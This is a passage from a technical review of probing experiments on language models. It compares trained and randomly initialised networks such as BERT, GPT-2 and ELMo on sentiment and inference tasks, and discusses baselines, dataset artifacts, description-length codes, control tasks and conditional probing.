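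A non-significant result is also compatible with a clear average benefit from pre-training. If the trained layer were 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the 100 untrained copies, about seven copies would match it, giving a p-value of 0.08. But the standard error of that average is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the trained layer would be 15 standard errors above it. The test therefore supports the claim that a lucky random network can match BERT on this task, but not that a typical one does. The comparison also includes only one trained BERT, so it can't show how much the result would vary if Google had repeated the pre-training.

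#### Sample size

Other work suggests that 1,000 test items are enough to detect a large gap between probes but not a small one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured how often a comparison of two probes reaches significance, aiming for at least 80%. In predicting a sentence's tense, a multilingual BERT and averaged GloVe vectors differed by about 3 points. Detecting that difference reliably took more than 1,024 test sentences, and 4,096 were enough. The researchers also damaged BERT by training it briefly on scrambled text, then tested whether a probe could tell when two words in a sentence had changed places. The damaged model was about 13 points worse, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect the difference.

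Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the sentences on which two probes disagree. If the first probe alone is right on 120 sentences and the second alone on 80, the statistic is (120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8, above the 3.84 needed for p < 0.05. The difference between these two networks would then be unlikely to come from the choice of test sentences, but the test would not show whether a different random initialisation could do better. Dead Salmons measures the variation between initialisations, so BERT could significantly beat almost every untrained copy in McNemar's test and still fail the Dead Salmons test against all 100.

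The size of the training set matters too. With 900 sentences and 769 parameters, a probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly, as Cover's theorem implies. Its accuracy on new sentences then depends heavily on how strongly the training procedure penalises large weights. In tagging, a small sample hurt the untrained networks most, so small samples don't always hide the effect of pre-training. Sentiment may be different because it is less prominent in BERT's averaged vectors than grammar is in its individual token vectors, so the trained network also needs many labels. No published learning curve for trained and untrained BERT on sentiment is available here to test this.

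Averaging the tokens probably also narrowed the gap, because it lets a probe on the untrained network classify a text by its individual words. Using the CLS token would probably have widened the gap, but only because the untrained network gathers information about the words into that token poorly, not because the trained network would have represented sentiment any better.

### A larger gap with GPT-2

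In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) found a very large gap in sentiment classification in a small experiment on GPT-2, a left-to-right language model. They trained linear probes on the final hidden layer with 300 hand-labelled tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset and tested them on another 59.

| Network | Accuracy on training tweets | Accuracy on test tweets |
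|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained GPT-2 | 95.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 85.7% | 57.8% |

The gap of 28.5 points is far larger than the standard errors, which are 0.6 for the trained network and 1.1 for the random one. It appeared with a third as much training data as the IMDb experiment used, so a small training set alone can't explain why that experiment found no clear difference between BERT and its untrained copies.

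The random baseline may be weaker than necessary. GPT-2's vectors have at least 768 numbers, so a linear probe can normally fit 300 tweets perfectly, whatever their labels. The probe on the random network got only 85.7% of its training tweets right, which suggests that training stopped early or that the random vectors were so similar that the probe learned slowly. Kutluozen and colleagues doubled an untrained image model's score by tuning only the probe's penalty on large weights. Tweets are also short, so a probe that relies on recognizing individual words may find no familiar sentiment word.

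How GPT-2 represents a text could matter as much. Programs often classify a text from GPT-2's last token, because only that token's vector can contain information about the whole text. In an untrained network, that vector would mostly reflect the last word, and a lookup would miss "funny" in the middle of a tweet. If Vargas and colleagues followed this practice, their random baseline would resemble a BERT probe on the CLS token more than one on averaged tokens. Their result is evidence that pre-training has a large effect in GPT-2, but it does not estimate the effect in BERT.

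### Separability in models that receive examples

In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) also studied how sentiment classes separate from layer to layer, but in a generative model, the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained a few labelled reviews from SST-2, followed by a new review for the model to label. Earlier research that they cite and replicate found that models process such prompts in two phases. In the early to middle layers, the hidden states of the two classes form separate groups. In later layers, the hidden states align with the directions that lead the model to output the label words.

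The first phase is close to linear separability as measured by a probe. The second is a stronger property, because a probe can use any direction that separates the classes, while the model's output depends on particular directions. A probe could therefore classify sentiment accurately from a middle layer before the model can output "positive" or "negative".

Choraria and colleagues tested how much of this effect comes from the examples. They calculated the average change that the examples caused in the hidden states, then added the same change to the hidden state of each review presented without examples. Scoring possible output words against this sum gave up to about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% when the examples were in the prompt.

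That 86% is not comparable to the 84% for a linear probe on BERT, although both are results on SST-2. Llama received labelled examples in its input, so its hidden states could reflect the task as well as the review. BERT's frozen vectors contain only the review, and the probe learns the task separately from thousands of labels. The Llama experiment also compares prompts with and without examples, which shows when sentiment becomes usable in a trained model. Because it doesn't test random weights, it can't show how much of that model's separability a random network would share.

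## Natural language inference

Natural language inference is the hardest of the four tasks for a linear probe. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained a linear classifier on the output of a frozen BERT-base, and it labelled 42.4% of MNLI sentence pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple text classifier gets about 54% without seeing the first sentence.

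No published study appears to have probed every layer of an untrained BERT on natural language inference, so the gap between trained and untrained BERT has not been measured. The closest evidence is that random sentence encoders do almost as well as trained ones on a smaller inference dataset.

### Reading the sentences together or apart

The first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. In the joint set-up, BERT processes both sentences together, so self-attention can compare words across them in every block. The probe receives one vector for the pair, either the CLS token's vector or the average of all token vectors. With three labels, it has 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 parameters.

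In the separate set-up, BERT encodes each sentence alone, giving a vector $u$ for the premise and $v$ for the hypothesis, so the probe has to compare them. To make this easier, experimenters usually join $u$, $v$, $|u-v|$ and $u*v$ end to end as the probe's input. The last two contain the absolute difference and the product of $u$ and $v$ at each of the 768 positions. With this input, the probe has 9,219 parameters.

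A linear probe given only $u$ and $v$ could not test whether they match. Suppose sentences differ only in the instrument someone plays, which one number represents as +1 for a guitar and −1 for a piano.

| Premise | Hypothesis | $u$ | $v$ | Match | Product | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | guitar | +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | 0 |
| piano | piano | −1 | −1 | yes | +1 | 0 |
| guitar | piano | +1 | −1 | no | −1 | 2 |
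| piano | guitar | −1 | +1 | no | −1 | 2 |

The probe's score is $au + bv + c$. The scores of the two matching pairs add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two non-matching pairs. The probe can't separate them, because the first total would have to be positive and the second negative. Longer vectors don't help, because the score is still one number for the premise plus one for the hypothesis. Adding the product $uv$ as an input solves the problem with a single positive weight, and adding the absolute difference $|u - v|$ solves it with a negative weight.

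In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) gave a linear classifier separate word counts for the premise and the hypothesis. It scored 66% on SNLI, a set of 550,000 pairs based on photo captions, while a fine-tuned BERT scored 91%. Classifiers given only the hypothesis score 67% to 69%, so the premise apparently didn't help the linear classifier.

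The product and difference stay the same if the sentences swap places, so they can't show which sentence entails the other. For example, playing a guitar implies making music, but not the reverse. They also compare only matching positions in the two vectors, so "guitar" and "instrument" look related only if the network already gives them similar vectors.

Even so, these features make an untrained network a much stronger baseline. Suppose that word vectors are random and have length 1, that word positions are again ignored, and that a premise of eight words and a hypothesis of six share four words. A probe that gives every entry of $u*v$ the same weight gets 4/(8 × 6), or about 0.083. For two sentences that share no words, it gets about zero, with a typical error of 0.005. The probe can therefore detect overlap even for words missing from its training data, which the lookup described earlier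 cannot do.

An untrained BERT should do worse in the joint set-up. Its nearly uniform attention mostly adds together the word vectors of both sentences, so a probe can recover little about which sentence a word came from. The gap between the same trained network and an untrained one could therefore be wider when BERT encodes the sentences together than when it encodes them separately.

### What the hypothesis gives away

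The two largest inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, contain clues to the label that are unrelated to the premise. For each premise, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The SNLI instructions used the example of two dogs running through a field. The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradictory one had the pets "sitting on a couch".

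Many workers wrote their hypotheses in similar ways. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses often use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", neutral ones add a purpose or a detail, and contradictions contain "nobody", "no" or "never". Length is also a clue to the label, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

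Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect with fastText, a classifier that uses only words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used an LSTM. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) repeated the test with RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, fine-tuned on hypotheses from both datasets. MNLI pairs are "matched" if they come from the same kinds of text as the training data and "mismatched" otherwise.

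| What sees only the hypothesis | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common label) | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| LSTM | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| RoBERTa | 71.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

A probe that gets 50% on MNLI is 15 points above the majority class, but it may have learned only the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, and nothing about how the two sentences relate. Even a probe on an untrained BERT could learn that "nobody" suggests a contradiction, just as it could learn that "dull" suggests a bad review. A probe on the same layer that receives only the hypothesis is therefore a fairer baseline than the majority class.

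The clues inflate the scores of strong models too. Gururangan and colleagues labelled the test pairs that fastText got wrong as hard. ESIM, a network designed for inference that aligns the words of the two sentences, scored 74.1% on all matched MNLI pairs but 59.3% on the hard ones. Like the filtered entity data, the hard subset by design disadvantages anything that relies on word identity.

SICK is a set of about 10,000 pairs. Its creators derived many of the sentences from existing ones by rule, and people then labelled the pairs. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 56.87% on it, exactly the majority baseline. That result doesn't rule out shortcuts that use both sentences, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows with a modified SNLI. The paper copies every SNLI pair three times, once with each label, and replaces each premise with the name of the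 label. A hypothesis-only model can then do no better than chance, but a model that sees both parts can solve the task without any inference. Word overlap is a milder clue that also requires both sentences, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found it highly predictive in SICK.

### Scores for frozen BERT

Ben-Zaken and colleagues used the joint set-up. The frozen row shows the results for the linear probe. They also tried training only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs, which make up 0.09% of BERT-base's parameters. RTE is a small inference dataset with two labels and 2,500 training pairs. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

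| What training changed | MNLI, matched | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only (frozen BERT) | 42.4% | 56.9% | 68.7% |
| Classifier and bias terms | 81.4% | 72.3% | 90.2% |
| All weights | 83.5% | 70.5% | 90.7% |

On MNLI, the probe scores about 11 points below fastText, which was given only half of the input. On RTE, it scores about 4 points higher than always giving the more common answer would, a difference of about a dozen correct answers among fewer than 300 validation pairs. Adjusting the bias terms then adds 39 points on MNLI. Adjusting a random selection of the same number of parameters instead reached 78.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the bias terms. Ben-Zaken and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly exposes what the model learned in pre-training.

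BERT's frozen hidden states contain the information needed for the task. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) fed a weighted mixture of all of BERT's frozen layers into ESIM and trained only the mixture and ESIM. This scored 84.6% on MNLI, the same as fine-tuning. Without BERT, ESIM scored 74.1%, so BERT's vectors added roughly 10 points. A linear probe does not recover this information, at least when it reads one vector from the last layer.

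BERT's low scores on entailment are partly due to the CLS token. On a scale where the best model's result is 100, Ma and colleagues got 72.4 with the CLS token and 89.3 with an average over tokens, a far larger difference than on text classification. Even with averaging, BERT's top layer scored 88.8, only slightly above the 88.2 for averaged GloVe vectors, whereas on text classification BERT led GloVe by 4.3 points. A BERT that they had fine-tuned on SNLI scored 97.5.

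A much weaker network can beat BERT-base's 42.4% if the set-up is more favorable. *Predict and Reconstruct* trained a small encoder only to predict masked words, for three passes over a modest corpus. With separate encoding, averaged tokens and all four feature vectors, it scored 51.4% on MNLI. I would not read this as evidence of better representations, because the probe also received cleaner information about the hypothesis, and 51.4% is still below fastText.

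There is little evidence on individual layers. Peters and colleagues probed each layer on two other sentence-pair tasks, paraphrase detection and similarity, and performance was mostly flat after the fourth layer, whereas performance on sentiment kept improving until the last layers. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) cut BERT down to three blocks, fine-tuned it on MNLI and got accuracy comparable to the full model's. That result suggests that most MNLI pairs need little processing, but it doesn't show at which layer the label becomes readable in a frozen BERT.

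### Random sentence encoders

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked how much trained sentence encoders gain over random ones. They built three encoders that turn the GloVe vectors of a sentence into one vector of 4,096 numbers:

- a random matrix that multiplies each word vector before pooling
- a bidirectional LSTM with random weights
- an echo state network, a random recurrent network whose settings let the influence of earlier words fade

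Only a logistic regression on top of the random encoders was trained. The results were averaged over five random seeds and compared with those of two trained encoders, SkipThought and InferSent. SkipThought was trained to generate the sentences before and after a given one. InferSent was trained on entailment labels, and the version below uses the same GloVe vectors as the random encoders.

In a further experiment, Wieting and Kiela made the word vectors random too. The "wholly random" column gives the best result from the random matrix, the random LSTM or a plain average of the 300-dimensional word vectors, across six ways of drawing the weights. Scores are accuracies, except those for relatedness and similarity, which are correlations multiplied by 100.

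| Task | Wholly random | Best random encoder over GloVe | SkipThought | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review snippets | 69.3 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| Customer reviews | 75.6 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Opinion polarity | 80.4 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Subjectivity | 86.5 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| SST-2 sentiment | **73.6** | **83.0** | **82.9** | **83.5** |
| Question type | 83.2 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
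| SICK relatedness | 81.0 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 88.5 |
| SICK entailment (SICK-E) | **82.1** | **83.1** | **79.5** | **84.1** |
| Paraphrase | 73.9 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Sentence similarity | 68.0 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 77.3 |

On average, InferSent scores 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder. SkipThought scores 0.4 points lower than that encoder, although it used older word vectors. On SICK-E, InferSent leads the best random encoder by only 1.0 point, even though it was trained on entailment labels. Other versions of InferSent reached 86.3% on SICK-E, so its lead there is between 1 and 3 points, depending on the version.

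Wieting and Kiela calculate that using GloVe vectors instead of random ones adds 9.3 points on SST-2 but only 1.4 on SICK-E, the two tasks that matter most here. Their calculation leaves out the echo state network. They explain that a random vector for an unseen word carries no information about its sentiment, but the classifier can still use the match if the word occurs in both sentences of a pair. This is the same effect as in the overlap calculation above, but on real data. A wholly random encoder achieves 93% of InferSent's gain over the majority class on SICK-E and about 70% on SST-2.

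In Peters and colleagues' experiments, frozen BERT with ESIM on top scored 84.8% on SICK-E, and fine-tuning gave 85.8%. These scores are only 2.7 and 3.7 points above those of a baseline with random word embeddings, a random encoder and a linear classifier. On SST-2, frozen BERT with a similarly large trained network on top reached 93.0%, more than 19 points above the fully random baseline. The gap on SICK-E is small mainly because the dataset leaves little room for a better encoder to improve the score.

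Vector size accounts for some of the random encoders' strength. Averages of 300-dimensional random word vectors scored at most 62.4% on SST-2 and 77.8% on SICK-E. With 4,096 dimensions, they reached 76.0% and 82.3%, slightly better than the wholly random encoders in the table. An echo state network with 24,576 dimensions and GloVe vectors reached 85.1% on SICK-E. BERT-base uses 768-dimensional vectors and combines words differently, so none of these scores is an estimate for an untrained BERT.

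Wieting and Kiela also tested whether the vectors show when two adjacent words in a sentence have been swapped. Averaged GloVe vectors scored 50.0% (chance), the echo state network scored 62.9%, and SkipThought scored 69.4%. Training helped with word order, but capturing it rarely raises scores on the ten main tasks.

### The missing untrained BERT

The most likely sources don't provide the missing untrained baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't test inference. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2018) includes a random encoder without pre-training in its runs on GLUE, a set of language tasks that contains MNLI and RTE. The overall GLUE score had a standard deviation of 0.4 across five runs with different seeds, which suggests that random encoders differ little from one another when scores are averaged over many tasks.

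In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) came closest to this comparison using BERT's own architecture. They gave BERT-base random weights and then trained all the weights on each task's labels, so they did not probe a frozen model.

| Starting weights, all then trained on the task | MNLI | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.0% | 52.7% | 49.5% |
| Pre-trained | 78.6% | 64.6% | 84.4% |

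The randomly initialised network scored 61.0% on MNLI, almost the same as the 62.0% RoBERTa scored from hypotheses alone. It learned essentially nothing on RTE and QNLI. On MNLI, it plausibly learned which words give away the label and never learned to compare sentences, though Kovaleva and colleagues didn't test it on hypotheses alone.

A linear probe on a frozen untrained BERT might score above 61.0%, even though it has far fewer weights to adjust than the whole network. On QNLI, training the whole network from scratch gave 49.5%, while Wu and colleagues' linear classifier on word counts got 62%, so a large network can fail to learn what a simple model learns easily.

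Wu and colleagues also trained randomly initialised BERTs of several depths on scrambled text. They replaced every occurrence of a word with the same different word, which destroys its meaning but preserves repetition. A pre-trained BERT fine-tuned on scrambled SNLI still scored 82% to 84%. Across their classification tasks, pre-trained networks beat randomly initialised ones of the same depth, and by more in deeper networks. Pre-training therefore provides something useful besides word meanings, possibly an ability to compare tokens across a text. However, all the weights in these networks were also trained on the labels.

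### Whether next-sentence prediction helps

Next-sentence prediction trains the CLS token on pairs of texts, so one might expect it to help with inference. Peters and colleagues found that frozen BERT with ESIM scored 85.5% on SICK-E validation data when BERT encoded the two sentences together and 81.2% when it encoded them separately. They conclude that BERT encodes relationships between sentences and suggest that next-sentence prediction explains its strength on similarity tasks.

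However, masked-word prediction could produce the same advantage without the second objective. A mention of a guitar in one text can help BERT predict a masked word in the next, so training on masked words could teach it to compare the two.

Next-sentence prediction also teaches a different distinction from the one inference needs. When the second text is not the true continuation, it comes from a random place in the corpus, so a change of topic is usually enough to identify it. In MNLI, all three hypotheses are about the premise's topic. For example, "The stage is empty" shares a topic with a sentence about a man playing guitar on stage but contradicts that sentence.

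The scores from frozen BERT fit this account. Ben-Zaken and colleagues' probe was 19 points above chance on QNLI, where relatedness is a useful clue, but only 7 points above the majority class on MNLI. If next-sentence prediction had made entailment linearly readable, it should have been readable from the CLS token. Part of the QNLI score can be explained without next-sentence prediction, since a classifier using only word counts reaches 62%.

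SkipThought's training objective also concerned neighbouring sentences, and it did worse on SICK-E than a random encoder, but it used older word vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. A better test would be to pre-train two BERTs that differ only in whether they have such an objective, then probe both while frozen. If the objective matters for inference, the BERT trained with it should do better mainly when the probe uses the CLS token of a joint pair, and its advantage should be much smaller when the probe uses separately averaged sentences.

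## How the gap changes with the baseline and the measure

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. Part-of-speech probes on the first layer tagged 97.8% of words correctly with the trained network and 95.7% with the partly random one. The gap was wider in description length, since sending the tags took 192 kilobits with the trained network's vectors and 294 with the other's. The baseline mattered even more than the measure, since Liu and colleagues' untrained ELMo had trailed the trained one by 38.6 points on tagging.

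| Vectors | Tags: accuracy | Tags: code length | Entity types: accuracy | Entity types: code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings alone | 91.3% | 462 kbit | 92.3% | 40 kbit |
| Trained embeddings, random first layer | 95.7% | 294 kbit | 93.5% | 35 kbit |
| Trained first layer | 97.8% | 192 kbit | 95.0% | 27 kbit |

### Trained embeddings below random layers

The partly random copy is a strong baseline because its embeddings contain much of what ELMo learned about individual words in pre-training. These character-based vectors place a new word ending in "ing" near other words with that ending, whereas a new word's vector in a fully random network gives the probe much less information.

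The random layers add context without losing much of the information in the embeddings. Voita and Titov used random orthonormal matrices, which rotate vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Words with similar embeddings therefore stay similar, apart from some distortion by the LSTM's gates, and each word's vector also gains some information about its neighbours.

This random mixing accounted for 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the trained first layer gained over the embeddings on tagging, but only 1.7 of the 10.5 points it gained on labelling phrases. This baseline therefore does unusually well on tagging, which helps explain why Tenney and colleagues attributed over 70% of ELMo's improvement across their tasks to the learned weights.

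Random layers can also make embeddings harder to probe, as they did with mBERT's trained embeddings in Acs and colleagues' tests. Each of those probes was trained on only 2,000 sentences, whereas Voita and Titov's tagging probe was trained on 115,812, probably enough to learn from noisier vectors.

Voita and Titov's probes were non-linear, but a linear probe gives a similar result. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM over ELMo's trained embeddings and fitted a linear tagging probe on the Penn Treebank. It scored 96.3%, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. ELMo's trained layers therefore add only 0.9 and 0.3 points of tagging accuracy over a random mixture of trained word vectors. These gaps don't measure pre-training's full contribution, because the baseline benefits from pre-training too.

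### How the online code works

Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives label $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x)$, the best code uses $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits for it. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The total is the probe's usual training loss, expressed in bits.

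But Bob has no probe. Alice could send its weights, which would make the message much longer. In the online code, they instead agree in advance on the form of the probe, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends the first block, of $m$ labels, without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train on those labels and get identical probes, $q_1$. Alice encodes the second block with $q_1$, both retrain on everything sent so far to get $q_2$, and so on. With $r$ blocks, of which $D_k$ is the $k$th, the length of the message is

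$$L = m\log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{r}\;\sum_{j\in D_k}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{k-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

Every block after the first tests a probe on labels it has not yet seen, so encoding the labels takes more bits when the probe learns slowly. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data.

The invented example below has 1,600 words, each a noun or a verb. For simplicity, it assumes that a probe with accuracy $a$ on a block always assigns probability $a$ to the label it predicts. Encoding the labels then takes an average of $-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ bits per word, which is 0.29 bits at 95% accuracy and 0.97 bits at 60%.

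| Words in block | Words already sent | Trained network | Cost | Untrained network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | no probe yet | 100 bits | no probe yet | 100 bits |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 47 bits | 60% | 97 bits |
| 200 | 200 | 95% | 57 bits | 70% | 176 bits |
| 400 | 400 | 95% | 115 bits | 80% | 289 bits |
| 800 | 800 | 95% | 229 bits | 90% | 375 bits |
| **Total** | | | **548 bits** | | **1,037 bits** |

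Suppose that both probes reach 95% accuracy after training on all 1,600 words. The accuracy gap is then zero, but the message for the untrained network is almost twice as long. If Bob already had the final probe, he would need about 458 bits in either case. The remaining 90 bits for the trained network and 579 for the untrained one come from having to learn the probe.

The online code summarizes a learning curve in one number, so an experimenter doesn't have to choose a single training size. Zhang and Bowman's tagging gap depended heavily on training size.

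Voita and Titov also computed a variational code, in which Alice does send the weights, but only as precisely as the labels require. The tags took 209 kilobits with the trained network and 273 with the partly random one. The baseline's message is therefore 31% longer than the trained network's in the variational code, compared with 53% longer in the online code.

#### Whether the code is more sensitive than accuracy

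Description length makes the gap look large partly because it is a total over two million words. The tags take 0.09 bits per word with the trained network and 0.14 with the partly random one. The trained network shortens the code by 35% and reduces tagging errors by 49%. For entity types, both reductions are 23%. Of the seven tasks Voita and Titov tested, only labelling phrases and classifying relations between nouns show a larger reduction in code length than in errors.

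Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random model less than half as much as the trained one. They base this on compression, which is the length of a code that uses no probe divided by the length of the online code. For tags, compression is 24.5 with the embeddings alone, 38.5 with a random first layer and 58.8 with the trained one, so the trained layer adds 2.5 times as much as the random one. In kilobits saved, the trained layer adds 1.6 times as much. Compression exaggerates differences between short codes because it divides by their length.

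### Whether filtering makes description length unnecessary

Choudhury and Kalra argue in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* that description length is unnecessary for large edge probing datasets. After they removed the items a probe could memorise, an ordinary linear probe showed a large gap between BERT and a random BERT on most of the datasets. They contrast this with the similar accuracies that Voita and Titov reported.

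The two studies used different baselines. Choudhury and Kalra's random BERT had random embeddings and was already far behind the trained model before any filtering. Voita and Titov's ELMo copy had trained embeddings, which also help with unfamiliar words, so filtering might widen its gap with the trained model much less. Neither study tested a partly random network on filtered data.

Choudhury and Kalra also have a theoretical objection. For a simple model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, a standard approximation puts the cost of describing the model at

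$$\frac{p}{2}\log n$$

plus a term that is negligible for large $n$. This cost is the same for trained and untrained vectors. If it held for linear probes, description length would add nothing to the ordinary loss when comparing the two networks.

The approximation seems far too coarse here. A linear probe for 48 tags on BERT-base has 36,912 parameters, and the OntoNotes training set has 2,070,382 words, so the formula gives about 387 kilobits. That is twice the length of the online code for the trained ELMo, which included the bits needed to learn a non-linear probe. Evidently, a probe can predict most labels well long before it has seen enough data to determine each weight precisely, and how soon depends on the vectors.

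Filtering also works only where items repeat, as words and names do. Film reviews and inference pairs rarely repeat, but a probe's learning curve is as easy to measure on them as on tags. Choudhury and Kalra caution against reading their paper as a general criticism of information-theoretic probing, though its title might suggest one.

### Random labels and selectivity

Description length and accuracy can rank two tasks in opposite orders of difficulty. In a control task, each word type has a fixed random tag. Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's layer 0, and it scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, a selectivity of −2.6 points.

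The result is negative because layer 0 identifies each word, which is all that a random tag depends on, whereas some real tags also depend on the sentence. The probe therefore ends up more accurate on the random tags, though they are harder to learn because it has to memorise each word's tag separately. The online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags, compared with 173 for the real tags.

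The variational probe was also smaller for real tags than for random ones. It started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and training removed the unnecessary ones. For real tags, 33 and 49 units remained, compared with 214 and 137 for random tags. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of ten probe designs, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten.

Selectivity also changes the gap between trained and random layers. These are Hewitt and Liang's linear-probe results on ELMo:

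| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained embeddings, untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 2 scores 0.3 points higher than the partly random network in accuracy and 10.8 points higher in selectivity. With a probe that has one hidden layer, it scores 0.1 points lower than that network in accuracy but still 7.2 points higher in selectivity.

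Almost all of the 10.8-point lead comes from a lower score on random tags, which means that word identity is harder to read from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe on this layer must therefore rely on something other than word identity to tag so well. This inference is reasonable but depends on the high score for real tags, because a network could also raise its selectivity just by making word identity harder to read, without making any tag easier to read.

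In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising memorisation at all. They point out that knowing individual words is part of knowing a language, and that the best solution to a control task is a plain lookup table. Their objection is strongest when the aim is to measure the total information a network contains about tags. Selectivity remains useful for the narrower question of how far a probe's score could come from a lookup.

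A control task has to match the shortcut that the experimenter suspects. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, says that a selective probe should fail to compress random labels at all. That standard would not suit word-level control tasks, because a probe can compress random tags when each word always gets the same tag. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the probe compressed such tags by a factor of 17 on ELMo's layer 0.

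*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Inserting states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

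### What a layer adds to the embeddings

Subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's score can hide information that only the layer has. Suppose a layer encodes the tags of ambiguous words but has lost most information about the tags of other words. In a hypothetical test, probes tag 90% of words correctly from the embeddings, 50% from the layer, and 97% from both together. The layer's score minus the embeddings' score is −40 points, even though adding the layer to the embeddings corrects most of the mistakes made with the embeddings alone.

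Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing for such cases. With $B$ for the baseline vector and $\phi(X)$ for the layer's vector, the two calculations are

$$\text{usual difference} = \mathrm{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

$$\text{conditional score} = \mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros fill the space where the layer's vector would be. In the example, the conditional score is 97 − 90 = 7 points. A linear probe on the joined vector adds a score from the embedding to a score from the layer, so the layer's score only has to correct the embedding's errors.

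Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and measured performance in bits per label. Their baseline was always the network's own trained embeddings. For ELMo, they found:

| Label | Layer 1, usual | Layer 2, usual | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 part-of-speech tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine-grained tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
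| Entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 2 adds 20% less information about the 17 tags than layer 1 when measured by the usual difference, but only 9% less by the conditional score. Much of the apparent loss is information that could be obtained from the embeddings.

The sentiment row also gives an idea of the measurement error, because the conditional score for layer 1 is 0.01 bits below the usual difference. With a perfectly fitted probe, the conditional score would never be lower, since the probe could ignore the embedding. Differences of that size, such as those between the two layers on entities, therefore mean little.

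The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, which has 12 blocks like BERT-base. The usual difference suggested that tagging information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embeddings fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. It also made the results for grammatical relations more similar across layers, but did not change the results for entities and sentiment.

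These scores measure the contribution of context, because the baseline includes the trained embeddings. An experimenter could isolate the effect of pre-training by setting $B$ to the hidden state of an untrained network, which Hewitt and colleagues did not do. The score would then measure what the trained layer adds for a probe that can already identify words and their neighbours.

### Why mutual information gives a gap of zero

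Pimentel and colleagues reached a more radical conclusion about baselines. They proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which an ideal reader's uncertainty about a label $T$ falls once the reader sees a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

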